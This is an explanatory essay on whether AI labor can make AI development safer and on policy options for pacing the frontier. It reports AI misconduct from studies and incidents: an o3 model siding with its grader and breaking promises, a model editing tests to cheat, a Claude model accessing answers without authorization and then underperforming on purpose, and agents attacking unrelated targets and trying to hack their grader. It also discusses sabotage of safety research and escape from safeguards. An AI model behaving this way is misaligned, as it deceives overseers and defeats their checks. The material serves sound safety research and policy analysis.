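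Mythos Preview also raised the capability frontier. A model that is seven months ahead of trend at building exploits is itself harder to contain, so the gap on the hacking axis could widen even while the world's software improves. Restricting access gave defenders a head start, but it was never likely to last long. Uren (2026) reported in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that by late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance no longer thought it possible to keep such capabilities from malicious actors. The fixes made during the head start raised the safety range once, and they remain useful after it ends.

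### Biological defenses and the detection of rogue systems

A rogue AI might also gain power by threatening people with an engineered disease. Carlsmith suggests using AI labor to develop cheap, rapid tests, better disease surveillance, protective equipment and faster vaccine production. He also mentions far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that may kill germs in indoor air without harming people. Each of these reduces what a rogue system could achieve with a given level of biological skill, so developers could safely build somewhat more skilled systems.

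These defenses probably take longer to deploy than software fixes. AI can speed up the design of a vaccine or a lamp, but factories still have to make it and people have to install or accept it. If the frontier rises ten points a year and a new defense takes three years to deploy, developers need to start on it when their systems are still 30 points below the level that makes it necessary.

Detecting rogue systems is useful after one has escaped. AI monitors could look for programs that copy themselves without permission or use computing power nobody has assigned them, and other tools could warn people when an AI is trying to manipulate them. Early detection lets people correct some escapes that would otherwise have led to catastrophe. Carlsmith adds that ordinary competition will also hinder a rogue AI, because an economy full of well-behaved AI systems will offer it fewer easy ways to make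 money, but he doubts that safety work should focus on this.

### Automated risk evaluation and forecasting

Better evaluation lets a developer use more of the range it already has. The developer that put the top of its range at 60 had to stop just short of 50 to keep its chance of overshooting to 5%, because its estimates of the range and the frontier were both uncertain. Halving the standard deviation of the range estimate from 6 to 3, with the frontier's still at 2, would let it advance to about 54. AI labor could help by designing and running tests, looking for holes in safety cases, and building deliberately misaligned models to test detection methods on.

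AI models already do some of this work routinely. Chen and colleagues ran the audit in their experiment with Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents situations that might provoke bad behavior and an AI judge scores the response. They also had a monitor read the records of every agent's work for signs of cheating, and a second review by Claude confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. Most of it consisted of retraining the same model hoping for a lucky score. Reading that much material would have taken people far longer than the experiments took.

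Carlsmith thinks forecasting is especially suitable for AI labor because events eventually show whether a forecast was right. Before each training run, a developer could ask an AI forecaster how capable the new system will be, then score the forecast after the run and use the result to improve the forecaster. With a reliable forecast of 65, the developer in the original example would have known not to begin the run that took it out of its safety range. Forecasts of catastrophe are harder to improve this way because there is no long series of outcomes to learn from.

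### How each safe model helps with the next

Most of these routes become more powerful as AI becomes more capable. A developer that can safely use an agent at 55 can put thousands of copies to work on safety. Suppose their work raises the safety range from 60 to 66. The developer can then safely build an agent at 64, which does better safety research and raises the range further. Carlsmith calls this the AI safety feedback loop.

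Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes how a developer might get a first trustworthy AI researcher without a deep theory of alignment. The developer trains a model and examines it with half a dozen or more largely independent methods. If one of them finds signs of misalignment, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training, changes something and tries again. According to the essay, this should work for systems at about the level of human experts but become unreliable for systems far above it. By then, the aligned human-level systems should be able to do much of the research needed for the next stage.

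Carlsmith also argues for using AI researchers on the grounds that aligning an AI that does safety research as well as the best human experts should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence. If people could align a superintelligence alone, they could also align the AI researcher and then have its help. Carlsmith would start with research that experiments or mathematics can check. Agents could use this research to improve oversight and to learn how models behave on tasks that are harder to check, which would help people later automate the more philosophical parts of alignment research.

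Some people reject the first step. As Carlsmith understands their position, the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-standing AI safety organization, think that AI labor will be unhelpful or unsafe until alignment research makes radical progress, and that unenhanced humans can't make that progress either. They would rather stop AI development for a long time and find ways to make people smarter. The experiments with automated researchers are some evidence against the claim that AI can't help, but they concern problems much easier to measure than the ones these critics have in mind.

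A feedback loop can also produce smaller gains each round. Suppose AI labor first raises the range by four points, and each point of newly safe capability then lets better AI labor raise it by r more points. If r is 0.5, the rises are 4, 2, 1 and so on, which amounts to a larger one-off rise that never exceeds eight points. If r is 0.9, the total approaches 40 points. The loop keeps raising the range indefinitely without other help only if r is at least 1. Nobody has measured r, and it could change as AI becomes more capable.

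The loop continues only if the developer also builds the more capable agents. If it holds its frontier at 55 while its range climbs to 70, the agents at 55 can keep working, but safety research gets no better labor. Carlsmith acknowledges in a footnote that heavy reliance on restraint would stall the feedback. Restraint can still be worthwhile when existing models have plenty left to contribute. Amodei thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of capable agents. He thinks researchers can now learn so much from current models that an extra year or two before capabilities reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

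Chen and colleagues give a reason to expect r to fall. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour to train and the tests were ready-made. More capable models may have failures that appear only during days of independent work, and a researcher may need many such runs to see one failure reliably. If a trial takes three days instead of half an hour, the same computer can run only one trial in the time it used to run 144. Capability research may slow down less because feedback on capability is easier to get. Alignment would then still improve, but too slowly to keep pace with the frontier.

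## Checking whether AI help has really raised the safety range

Suppose the developer whose safety range ends at 60 puts its AI agents to work on safety for a few months. They deliver a new training method, a better monitor, and a safety case for the claim that the range now reaches 70. The developer accepts the safety case and builds an agent at 65. That agent is five points inside the range if the research is right, but five points outside if it is wrong and the range still ends at 60. At the earlier hazard of 0.002 a month per point, a year spent five points outside carries an 11% chance of catastrophe. In that case the developer would have been safer without AI help, because it would have stopped at 60.

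Carlsmith sees three basic ways for AI help to fail. People may be unable to judge the AI's work, a power-seeking AI may sabotage safety work in particular, and an AI capable enough to help may already be too dangerous to use. He adds three practical worries: AI may become good at safety research later than at capability research, too little time may be left to use it, and companies may invest too little in using it. Most of these failures would leave signs that a developer can look for.

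### Work that people can't judge

An AI with no hidden aims can still produce bad safety research. It may tell reviewers what they already believe, cheat on the test that scores it, or produce something so unfamiliar that reviewers can't judge it. Reaching different conclusions for reviewers with different views would be a sign of the first problem. Tests the AI couldn't see often reveal cheating, because its method fails them after passing the ones it could see. If competent reviewers keep disagreeing about a result, they probably can't judge it.

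Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about alignment research that experiments can check, because physicists and biologists have a good record of judging experimental work. He worries more about research that people can judge only by thinking and arguing about it, as in philosophy. A safety case always includes some judgments of this second kind. An experiment can show that a monitor caught 95% of staged escape attempts, but someone still has to decide whether the staged attempts resemble real ones.

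Companies have the same trouble judging AI's work on capabilities, so they have a commercial reason to solve it. But mistakes in capabilities work are usually less serious, because a company can repeat a failed training run but may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

A developer can also test its reviewers, as Carlsmith suggests, by planting subtle errors in a piece of research and seeing whether they can find them with AI help. Suppose the reviewers find 18 of 20 planted errors, along with nine real ones. If they find 90% of all errors, they have probably missed one real error. But 20 is a small sample, and their true rate could be as low as 68%, in which case they have missed about four. Both estimates assume that real errors are no harder to find than planted ones.

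### Models that aim to please the grader

Developers train current models partly by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's answers and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. A model may learn to do what its developers want or whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave the same way, so developers can't tell them apart with ordinary tests.

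In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented memos, news articles and academic papers about a world in which the grader prefers one thing and some other party prefers the opposite. They trained another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The difference in behavior between the copies shows whose preferences the model follows.

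The researchers needed the documents to cover both the grader and the users because a well-meaning model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like it too. They kept these preferences out of the prompt because stating them there might lead a capable model to recognize the test and give the answer it thinks the evaluators want.

The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. They began with harmless coding-style questions, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly sided with the grader against each of the other parties, which were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented European law. Its choices among those three changed comparatively little, which suggests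 that it had not simply become more responsive to authority. The trend was clear on some coding tests and weak or uncertain on others.

They then tested the earliest and latest versions on honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its task by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

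| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the early version's odds of breaking the promise, but multiplied the late version's odds by 68. When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise 91% of the time, even though it had also read in the documents that OpenAI's leaders wanted the task finished. Anyone who tested it only under those conditions would have thought it very honest. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

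Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models they had trained to please one party, and it mostly identified that party. They also tried it on a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained on coding tasks until it learned to cheat by editing the tests. On short programming tasks, this model shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

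The evidence about how the tendency grows comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks. It covers unfinished versions of o3, so it doesn't show how the released model behaves. The method also needed a lot of adjustment before it worked, so finding no effect in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to change its beliefs.

A model like the late version of o3 can make a developer think its safety range has risen when it hasn't. Suppose an agent misbehaves on 20% of difficult tasks, and AI researchers find a training method that cuts this to 2% on the company's audit. If the agent has only learned what graders check for, it may still misbehave 20% of the time when it thinks nobody is grading it. If it suspects a grader in 30% of real tasks, its overall rate in use is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20% = 14.6%. The audit shows a 90% reduction in misbehavior, but the reduction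 in use is only 27%. For loss of control, the improvement may be even smaller, because the most dangerous opportunities are probably those where the agent thinks nobody is watching.

The AI that does the research may also have learned to please graders. If so, it may look for whatever training method scores best on the audit, whether or not the method makes the agent safer. A hidden test like the one Anthropic's researchers used can catch methods that exploit the tests the AI could see, but it doesn't catch an agent that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested.

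Repeated testing adds to the problem, and Anthropic acknowledges that reusing the same tests creates selection pressure that undermines them. In its August experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data. If a useless set has a 2% chance of looking good on a noisy test, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 50 useless sets will look good. The final check therefore has to use a test that wasn't used to choose the method.

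### Sabotage

An AI that wants power has a reason to do capability research well and safety research badly. One sign of this would be safety work that is worse than its capability work. Suppose an AI finds 90% of planted bugs in ordinary training code, but only 60% of equally difficult bugs in a monitor's code. The gap could have an innocent explanation, since alignment is a young field with fewer examples for AI to learn from, but the developer should find out why it exists before relying on the monitor.

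Checking finished work can't reveal research that an AI has held back. A better test is to try other prompts or a little extra training. If either suddenly produces much better safety research, the AI was probably already capable of it. Models have already shown that they can underperform on purpose. Højmark and colleagues cite a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score might look suspicious.

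Review also needs to be stricter when an AI might sabotage the work. Carlsmith points out that a saboteur can design a flaw to stay hidden long after the review is over, and that physics and biology, despite their good record, have rarely had to deal with such flaws. The developer in the earlier example should therefore ask another AI to hide some of the planted errors as well as it can. If reviewers find 90% of the ordinary errors but only half of the carefully hidden ones, the developer should use the lower figure for an AI whose motives are in doubt.

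In 2025 Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming, and plausible that the first AI systems able to match top alignment researchers would not scheme either. If they do, developers may be able to detect and prevent it. His last resort is to get useful research out of a scheming AI by checking everything it produces and blocking its opportunities to do harm. He considers this very dangerous, and says developers in that position should first look for a different plan, such as capability restraint.

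### AI that is too dangerous to use

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to improve safety radically but, given the safeguards around it, has no way to disempower humanity. Such a spot may not exist. If AI becomes really useful for safety research at a capability level of 60 and could defeat the safeguards at 70, developers can use its help between those levels without depending on its good intentions. If it could defeat the safeguards at 58, they would have to depend on its good intentions whenever they used that help.

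Tests of the safeguards would reveal this failure. Before a developer gives agents the access they need for research, it can have a separate team try to break out using the same agents with the same access, trained or instructed to cooperate with the team. If the team succeeds, the agents are too dangerous for the job in that setup, however good their research is. The access matters as much as the model, because an agent that can change the company's training code has options that an agent reviewing a written argument lacks.

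### Help that comes late or gets too few resources

Good research can also fail to raise the safety range in time. A developer can check whether AI's safety skills lag behind its capability skills by tracking when it reaches the same standard in each. There are already signs of a lag, since METR found no use for the evaluations that AI models designed, even as capability progress at Anthropic sped up. The comparison is rough, because designing evaluations is only one part of safety research and AI does much of its capability work under human direction.

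The developer can check whether there is enough time by comparing how long the remaining safety work will take with how soon the frontier will reach the new level. If agents need ten months to make level 70 safe and the frontier gets there in six, the work will be finished four months too late, even if the research is flawless.

Underinvestment should be the easiest failure to detect, at least for someone who can see a company's accounts. The relevant figures are the computing power and staff time that safety research received, since a company can announce an automated safety program and then give it only the chips that capability research isn't using. Carlsmith also mentions the tedious work of adapting AI to a particular job, such as building tools and collecting good examples. If a company does this work for capability research but neglects it for safety, the same model will be much better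 at capability research than at safety research.

### The case for solving alignment first

Some critics think these checks miss the main problem. In *The Compendium*, Leahy, Alfour and colleagues argue that controlling superhuman AI will take Nobel-level breakthroughs and billions or trillions of dollars, and that there probably isn't enough time. They think plans like Carlsmith's contain an "ordering error". Carlsmith quotes their objection that "we first need to achieve alignment to safely and effectively leverage AIs". On this view, people can rely on an AI's alignment research only if they can trust the AI or check its work. They can't trust an AI they haven't aligned, and if they understood alignment well enough to check the work, they would need much less help. Such plans therefore assume that somebody solves alignment along the way, without explaining how.

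Disagreements among human experts support the claim that alignment research is hard to check. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that people spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or the researcher Paul Christiano, even though both were human and, he believes, honest. An AI wouldn't be human and might be dishonest, and people would have much less time to decide whether to believe it.

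MIRI's *The Problem* gives another reason to distrust experience with weaker systems. It argues that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear at capability levels that are safe to study. Developers normally improve AI by letting it fail, finding out why and trying again. With superintelligence, they would have to get many things right on the first critical try. If MIRI is right, AI labor could raise the safety range through every level people can test without bringing it any closer to covering superintelligence.

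Carlsmith answers the ordering objection by arguing that developers first need only an AI that does safety research about as well as the best human experts, and that they can keep supervising it. Making such an AI safe may require little progress on the hardest conceptual questions, just as building an AI that can do physics doesn't require solving physics.

This is a good answer to the claim that the plan is circular, but it depends on the first AI researcher being trustworthy enough, or its work checkable enough, to start the process. The o3 experiment partly supports both sides. It shows that good behavior can depend heavily on what a model thinks its grader wants, as critics fear, but also that researchers can expose such a tendency by experiment without first having a theory of alignment.

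Carlsmith agrees with MIRI that new levels of capability can bring new problems, but he argues that researchers can find some of these problems by studying a superintelligence directly, if it doesn't have an immediate chance to take over. He also agrees that nobody can safely test whether an AI would refuse a real chance to take over the world, and a later essay in his series, *Giving AIs safe motivations*, treats this as the most fundamental difficulty in shaping what AI systems want. But he thinks experience is still useful. He doesn't need to hand a friend a knife to be quite confident, from what he knows of the friend, that the friend won't stab him. This kind of evidence is weaker for AI, because people know far more about other people than about superintelligences, and the friend hasn't spent years in training to pass tests of peacefulness.

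### Doubts about the feedback loop and the AI scientist

Other skeptics deny that safety has a feedback loop comparable to that of capabilities. They argue that a more capable AI is better at capability research, so progress in capabilities speeds up further progress. Making an AI safer does not in itself make it better at safety research. It only allows the developer to use more capable AI, which the developer must then choose to use for safety research. Since commercial incentives favor capabilities, each advance may leave safety further behind, and only a pause would let it catch up.

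The best reply is that the AI workforce could be very large. Suppose a company's agents supply three million years of labor a year, each working 50 times as fast as a person, and the company gives a fifth of that labor to alignment. In two months, alignment gets 100,000 years of work, as much as 12,000 people could do in just over eight years. Safety could advance a long way even with the smaller share. But the calculation assumes that the agents are capable and trustworthy enough to do good work where nobody can check it, and that the research doesn't have to wait for slow experiments. If either assumption fails, most of those 100,000 years may contribute little.

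In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak supports using AI for safety research but doesn't expect an AI scientist to solve the problem. He thinks there will be no clear interval between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the wide use of powerful agents. He therefore wants companies to devote a constant and sufficiently large share of their computing power to safety, rather than plan to use AI for safety first and everything else later. Anthropic's experience in 2026 fits his prediction about the interval, since Claude Opus 4.8 was already a public product when the company tested it as an automated alignment researcher.

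He also doesn't expect a single brilliant insight to make AI safe. As in computer security, safety will need many imperfect layers of defense, and some of them have to be in place before anyone can use an AI scientist's discoveries. A discovery also raises the safety range only once developers put it into use, which can take years. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data hasn't been altered, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

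Carlsmith could accept most of this. He also expects safety to improve through very many separate contributions. The remaining disagreement is mainly about timing and how much a developer gains by holding the frontier still while its AI researchers work.

### What evidence could settle

Experiments can settle several of these disputes, at least for a particular generation of AI. They can show whether reviewers catch hidden errors, whether safety training makes models less sensitive to what they believe about graders, and whether a method that works on one model works on the next. Company records can show whether safety research gets its share of resources.

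Repeated success is weaker evidence on MIRI's claim. Suppose someone thinks MIRI and Carlsmith are equally likely to be right. They expect a method that works on one generation of models to work on the next with a probability of 90% if Carlsmith is right and 60% if MIRI is. Three successes would raise their confidence in Carlsmith's view from 50% to 77%, while a single failure at the start would have lowered it to 20%. But MIRI's main claim concerns AI with a real chance to take over, and no safe test can cover that case. Someone who takes the claim to imply the same 90% success rate for weaker AI would learn nothing from the three successes about which side is right. Before running such tests, the two sides would need to agree on which failures they expect and at what level of capability.

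### Checks for a claimed rise in the range

A claim that AI help has made a new level of capability safe should pass the checks below. Until it does, the developer should treat the old limit as the top of its safety range.

1. The claim names both a level and a use. Research that makes an agent at 65 safe to test in a sealed environment may not make it safe to employ as a researcher.
2. The method works on a fresh test that neither the AI researchers nor the training process has seen, and it still works after further training.
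3. The new agent behaves about equally well whatever it believes the grader rewards.
4. Human reviewers can find most of the errors planted in similar research, including errors that another AI tried hard to hide.
5. The safety case still holds without any step that rests only on an AI's unsupported judgment.
6. The AI researchers do about as well on safety tasks as on other tasks of similar difficulty, and a separate team has failed to break out using the same agents and access.
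7. The new safeguards are running, with enough staff and computing power behind them, before the frontier reaches the new level.

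## Holding the frontier back when it nears the limit

A developer whose new safeguards won't be ready in time has to hold its frontier back until they are, but it can usually do so only for a while. A company with a six-month lead over its rivals can use those months to work on safety without falling behind, which Carlsmith calls "burning a lead". After that it has to speed up again or drop out of the race. Countries face the same limit. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and methods. If the United States can hold back for only about a year, the timing matters.

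### When to use a limited amount of restraint

Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety*, suggests holding the frontier back in the "sweet spot", where AI can radically improve safety but can't yet disempower humanity. Suppose agents at capability level 50 make safety research twice as fast, agents at 62 make it ten times as fast, and the safeguards would hold any agent up to 70. A one-year pause would then produce two years' worth of ordinary research at 50 and ten years' worth at 62. A pause at 72 might produce even more, but the developer would be depending on the good intentions of agents that could defeat its safeguards. The best level may also differ by task, since AI may be able to help rivals negotiate before it can do good alignment research.

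Gan's work on pacing suggests that waiting for better AI gains less than this example implies. In Gan's 18-month scenario, which starts with AI that fully automates coding, a 12-month pause at the outset cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15% if the computing power used for capability research moves to safety research. No later pause does better. Waiting helps noticeably only if stronger AI makes safety research more productive and early findings also go out of date. If productivity triples over the period and half of the early knowledge no longer applies by the end, the best time to pause is after about nine months, which still leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. These results are a reason not to delay a pause until the last and best moment in Carlsmith's sweet spot, though they don't refute Carlsmith, because AI that automates coding may already be in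 that sweet spot.

Carlsmith has his own doubts about planning to brake late. Early restraint may increase the restraint available later rather than use it up, because it gives governments practice, gets inspectors in place and makes stricter policies seem possible. All-out racing builds momentum against restraint, and people have good reason to doubt a promise to brake at the last second. Waiting at the sweet spot is also frightening, because AI at that level could drive very rapid progress if someone used it for capability research, and the safeguards may be all that prevents it from taking over.

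Waiting until the frontier nears the limit would also require acting fast. At full speed in Gan's scenario, the frontier takes 15 months to climb the lower half of the capability range and only three to climb the upper half, where three quarters of the danger lies. If a government recognized the danger at the halfway point and took three months to act, the frontier would already have reached the top of the range.

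The AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive pacing should begin by about the time AI can fully automate coding. Its members' median forecasts for that fall between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin now, but all want moderate trials immediately so that governments and companies learn how to pace AI development.

### Four ways to slow development

The employees' letter of July 2026 didn't recommend a particular method of pacing. About a week later, the AI Futures Project proposed four options for American regulation.

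| Option | What it holds fixed | What an inspector must observe |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Capability research and training, at zero | That no computing power trains or improves models |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for published safety research | What each job is for, and whether the safety work is public |
| Nine-month lag | The minimum age of any model that helps with AI research | Which model each research project uses, and what counts as AI research |
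| Monthly risk limit | Each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for example 1% a month | The risk itself, as independent assessors estimate it |

A pause is the easiest option to enforce. The government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers, so any training run would break the rule. Companies could still stockpile training data beforehand, and their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run. The simplest version also takes computing power away from safety research, so the group sees it as a stopgap until a better rule is ready.

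Minimum shares leave some room for progress, but an inspector then has to tell safety research from capability research. This is hard because much research is both, and companies understand their own work better than regulators do. The group would therefore make companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the safety share. A company that used this share for capability research would pay the whole cost and give its competitors the results. But companies might also keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the experiments less relevant. For this reason, the group would start with a share of about 5%, allow some exceptions to publication, and raise the share once the arrangement works.

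If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as it does in Gan's scenario, such a rule makes capability research about 2.5 times slower by cutting its share of a company's computing power from 50% to 7.7%. The 18-month climb would then take 45 months if the company's total computing power stayed fixed, but it takes 30 because the total keeps growing.

Safety research can also take its computing power from customers alone, which leaves the frontier's dates unchanged and uses up none of the lead over rivals. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, finds that doing this early cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less dangerous case. With the same limit on customers' losses, the best rule that also slowed capability research reduced the risk by less than one additional percentage point. Shifting computing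 power from customers to safety research is therefore a sensible first step, but a 51% risk is still far too high.

The nine-month lag slows development most when AI is improving fastest, because a nine-month-old model is then furthest behind the frontier. It is a small burden if AI never starts to improve itself rapidly, so people who don't expect rapid self-improvement have less reason to object. It also postpones the danger of sabotage. But the delay comes late, when the models already in use are dangerous. If safety research achieved nothing in the extra time, a lag long enough to use up a year of lead would add 16.8 points to the risk in Gan's scenario. Minimum shares would add only 5.4 points, because more of the extra time comes at lower levels of capability.

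A risk limit targets the danger directly. A company with a strong safety case can advance quickly, and one that catches a model misbehaving has a reason to withdraw it. The limit also rewards safer designs that cost more to run. But the risk can only be estimated, so companies will press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use a high estimate to punish a company it dislikes. A rule that sets the same share of computing power for everyone would make such favoritism harder to disguise.

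If safety research is less productive than expected, minimum shares and lags lead to more risk, because they fix the dates at which new capabilities arrive. A risk limit keeps the risk fixed and leads to a longer delay instead. Gan sets the limit so that staying within it requires a 12-month delay if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The delay grows to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

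Gan also compared the rules under ten different assumptions about how safety research works. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe by 15 to 71 points, and an early pause with safety research lowered it by 21 to 68. The effect of a risk limit ranged from a fall of 74 points to a rise of 24, and the effect of a lag from a fall of 36 to a rise of 12. A government that knows little about how safety research works should therefore probably start with minimum shares or an early pause, even though a risk limit works best in favorable conditions.

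The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In August it considered a well-run risk limit ideal but difficult to set up. By the end of November it thought pacing through safety cases was wrong for now and preferred to limit the computing power companies use for capability research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log and classify every job on its chips, then publish the totals after an independent audit. They count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, so a company can't escape the limit by labeling a mixed project as safety work. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the period of rapid AI self-improvement by about a year. They don't expect that year to be enough to prevent a takeover, and would use it to establish a more lasting policy.

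### Keeping both a risk limit and a deadline

A government that worries about rivals may promise both to keep the monthly risk below a limit and to delay development by no more than a year. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out when the government can keep both promises.

The scenario's limit, or ceiling, is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, about 1.6% each. Without any safety research, the last and most capable model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use. That is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times:

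log₂(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 5.84 halvings

If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving takes about 2.9 months. This is only 2.7 times as fast as with the usual 5% share, because extra computing power brings diminishing returns. The minimum time for safety research is then

5.84 × 2.94 ≈ 17.2 months

Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available. If safety research is less productive than the scenario assumes, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. They exceed 30 once productivity falls below 0.57 (17.2/30) of the assumed value, and then a government cannot keep both promises under any rule.

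Even 0.57 may not be enough, since the calculation leaves no computing power for building the more capable models. Gan therefore considers a plan in which companies spend the first year entirely on safety research while their total computing power quadruples. They can then follow the original development path with an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and use almost all the rest for safety. Every new capability arrives exactly a year late. This plan works if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value. The threshold is higher than 0.57 partly because development uses some computing power, but mainly because training each new model is dangerous in itself, apart from the danger of using it.

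The price for customers depends on how confident the government can be about productivity.

| Lowest productivity the government can't rule out (assumed value = 1) | Can it guarantee both promises? | Five-year value of services customers lose | Chance of catastrophe at that productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.57 | No | – | – |
| 0.57 to 0.69 | Unknown | – | – |
| 0.69 | Yes, with 12 months of safety research first | 13% | 8% |
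| 1 | Yes, with 7.5 months of safety research first | 4.1% | 8% |

The figure at full speed is 75%, compared with 8% here. But the five-year figures understate how severe the sacrifice would feel. With productivity at 0.69, customers get no service for 30 months, and the five-year loss looks small only because AI services are worth much more afterward. Even in the case with the smaller loss, customers lose about half the value of the first two years.

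A hazard held at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would add up to a 77% chance of catastrophe, so the ceiling alone does not keep the risk to 8%. The plan has a lower risk because it stays well below the ceiling for most of the time and reaches it only at the end.

All these results depend on inputs that Gan describes as judgments rather than estimates. The 18 months, the 75% risk and the year of allowable delay come from an example by the AI Futures Project, which called itself "highly uncertain" about both the speed of development and the difficulty of alignment. Gan also used this example to set the assumed productivity, choosing the value at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk to 40%, the group's figure for good regulation.

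Different inputs can change the answer a lot. If rivals were only six months behind, safety research would need at least 0.72 of the assumed productivity instead of 0.57. If every model were less dangerous, so that full speed carried a 25% risk, the same ceiling would require only 0.35. Gan's plan also assumes that what researchers learn from early models keeps protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge loses its value, the plan needs safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes. The plan would look worse still if MIRI is right that the problems of superintelligence don't appear in weaker systems.

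### How much time is enough

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. The other was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

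His plan began with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as supervisors sometimes do in banks. Anthropic committed to this on its own. The next step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with governments' help where the law makes such agreements difficult. The last step was to seek an agreement with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone could verify it.

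By late November, Amodei wanted legislation. In his second essay, he calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. The speed limit resembles the nine-month lag but is shorter. A company that develops a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic would voluntarily try a 14-day version.

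A day later, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project replied in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, which welcomed the waiting period but estimated that it would gain little time. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two months, and AI that automates nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively. Postponing a large training run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model somewhat understates this effect. Companies can keep finding better methods while one run waits, so the length of a pause in training is a poor measure of how much it delays the frontier.

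The larger disagreement is about how low the risk can go. Amodei writes that "with the right choices, we can make [the risks from AI] very small" and says little in the essay about international agreement. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slower development. The American lead is much shorter than that, so those years probably require an agreement with China. The group doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

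Gan's numbers partly support Lifland. The plan that uses the whole year of delay still leaves an 8% risk if safety research is only just productive enough for the plan to work. By the same arithmetic, a second year of safety research at the start would reduce the risk to between 2% and 3%, but the plan would then miss the deadline by a year. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, one year of delay can reduce the risk to 2%. Whether a domestic slowdown is enough therefore depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured, and on how small a risk counts as "very small".

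Amodei and Lifland also disagree about pausing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because he believes that AI has great benefits, that authoritarian states must not build it first, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it could not build AI safely. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If negotiations failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

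### Whether companies will hold themselves back

Amodei's assurance that Anthropic would stop is weaker than a commitment to stop under conditions named in advance. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision when it organized a November statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", as The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). Anthropic may still pause if it sees enough danger, but without a commitment, outsiders can't tell beforehand how much danger that would take or show afterward that the company should have stopped.

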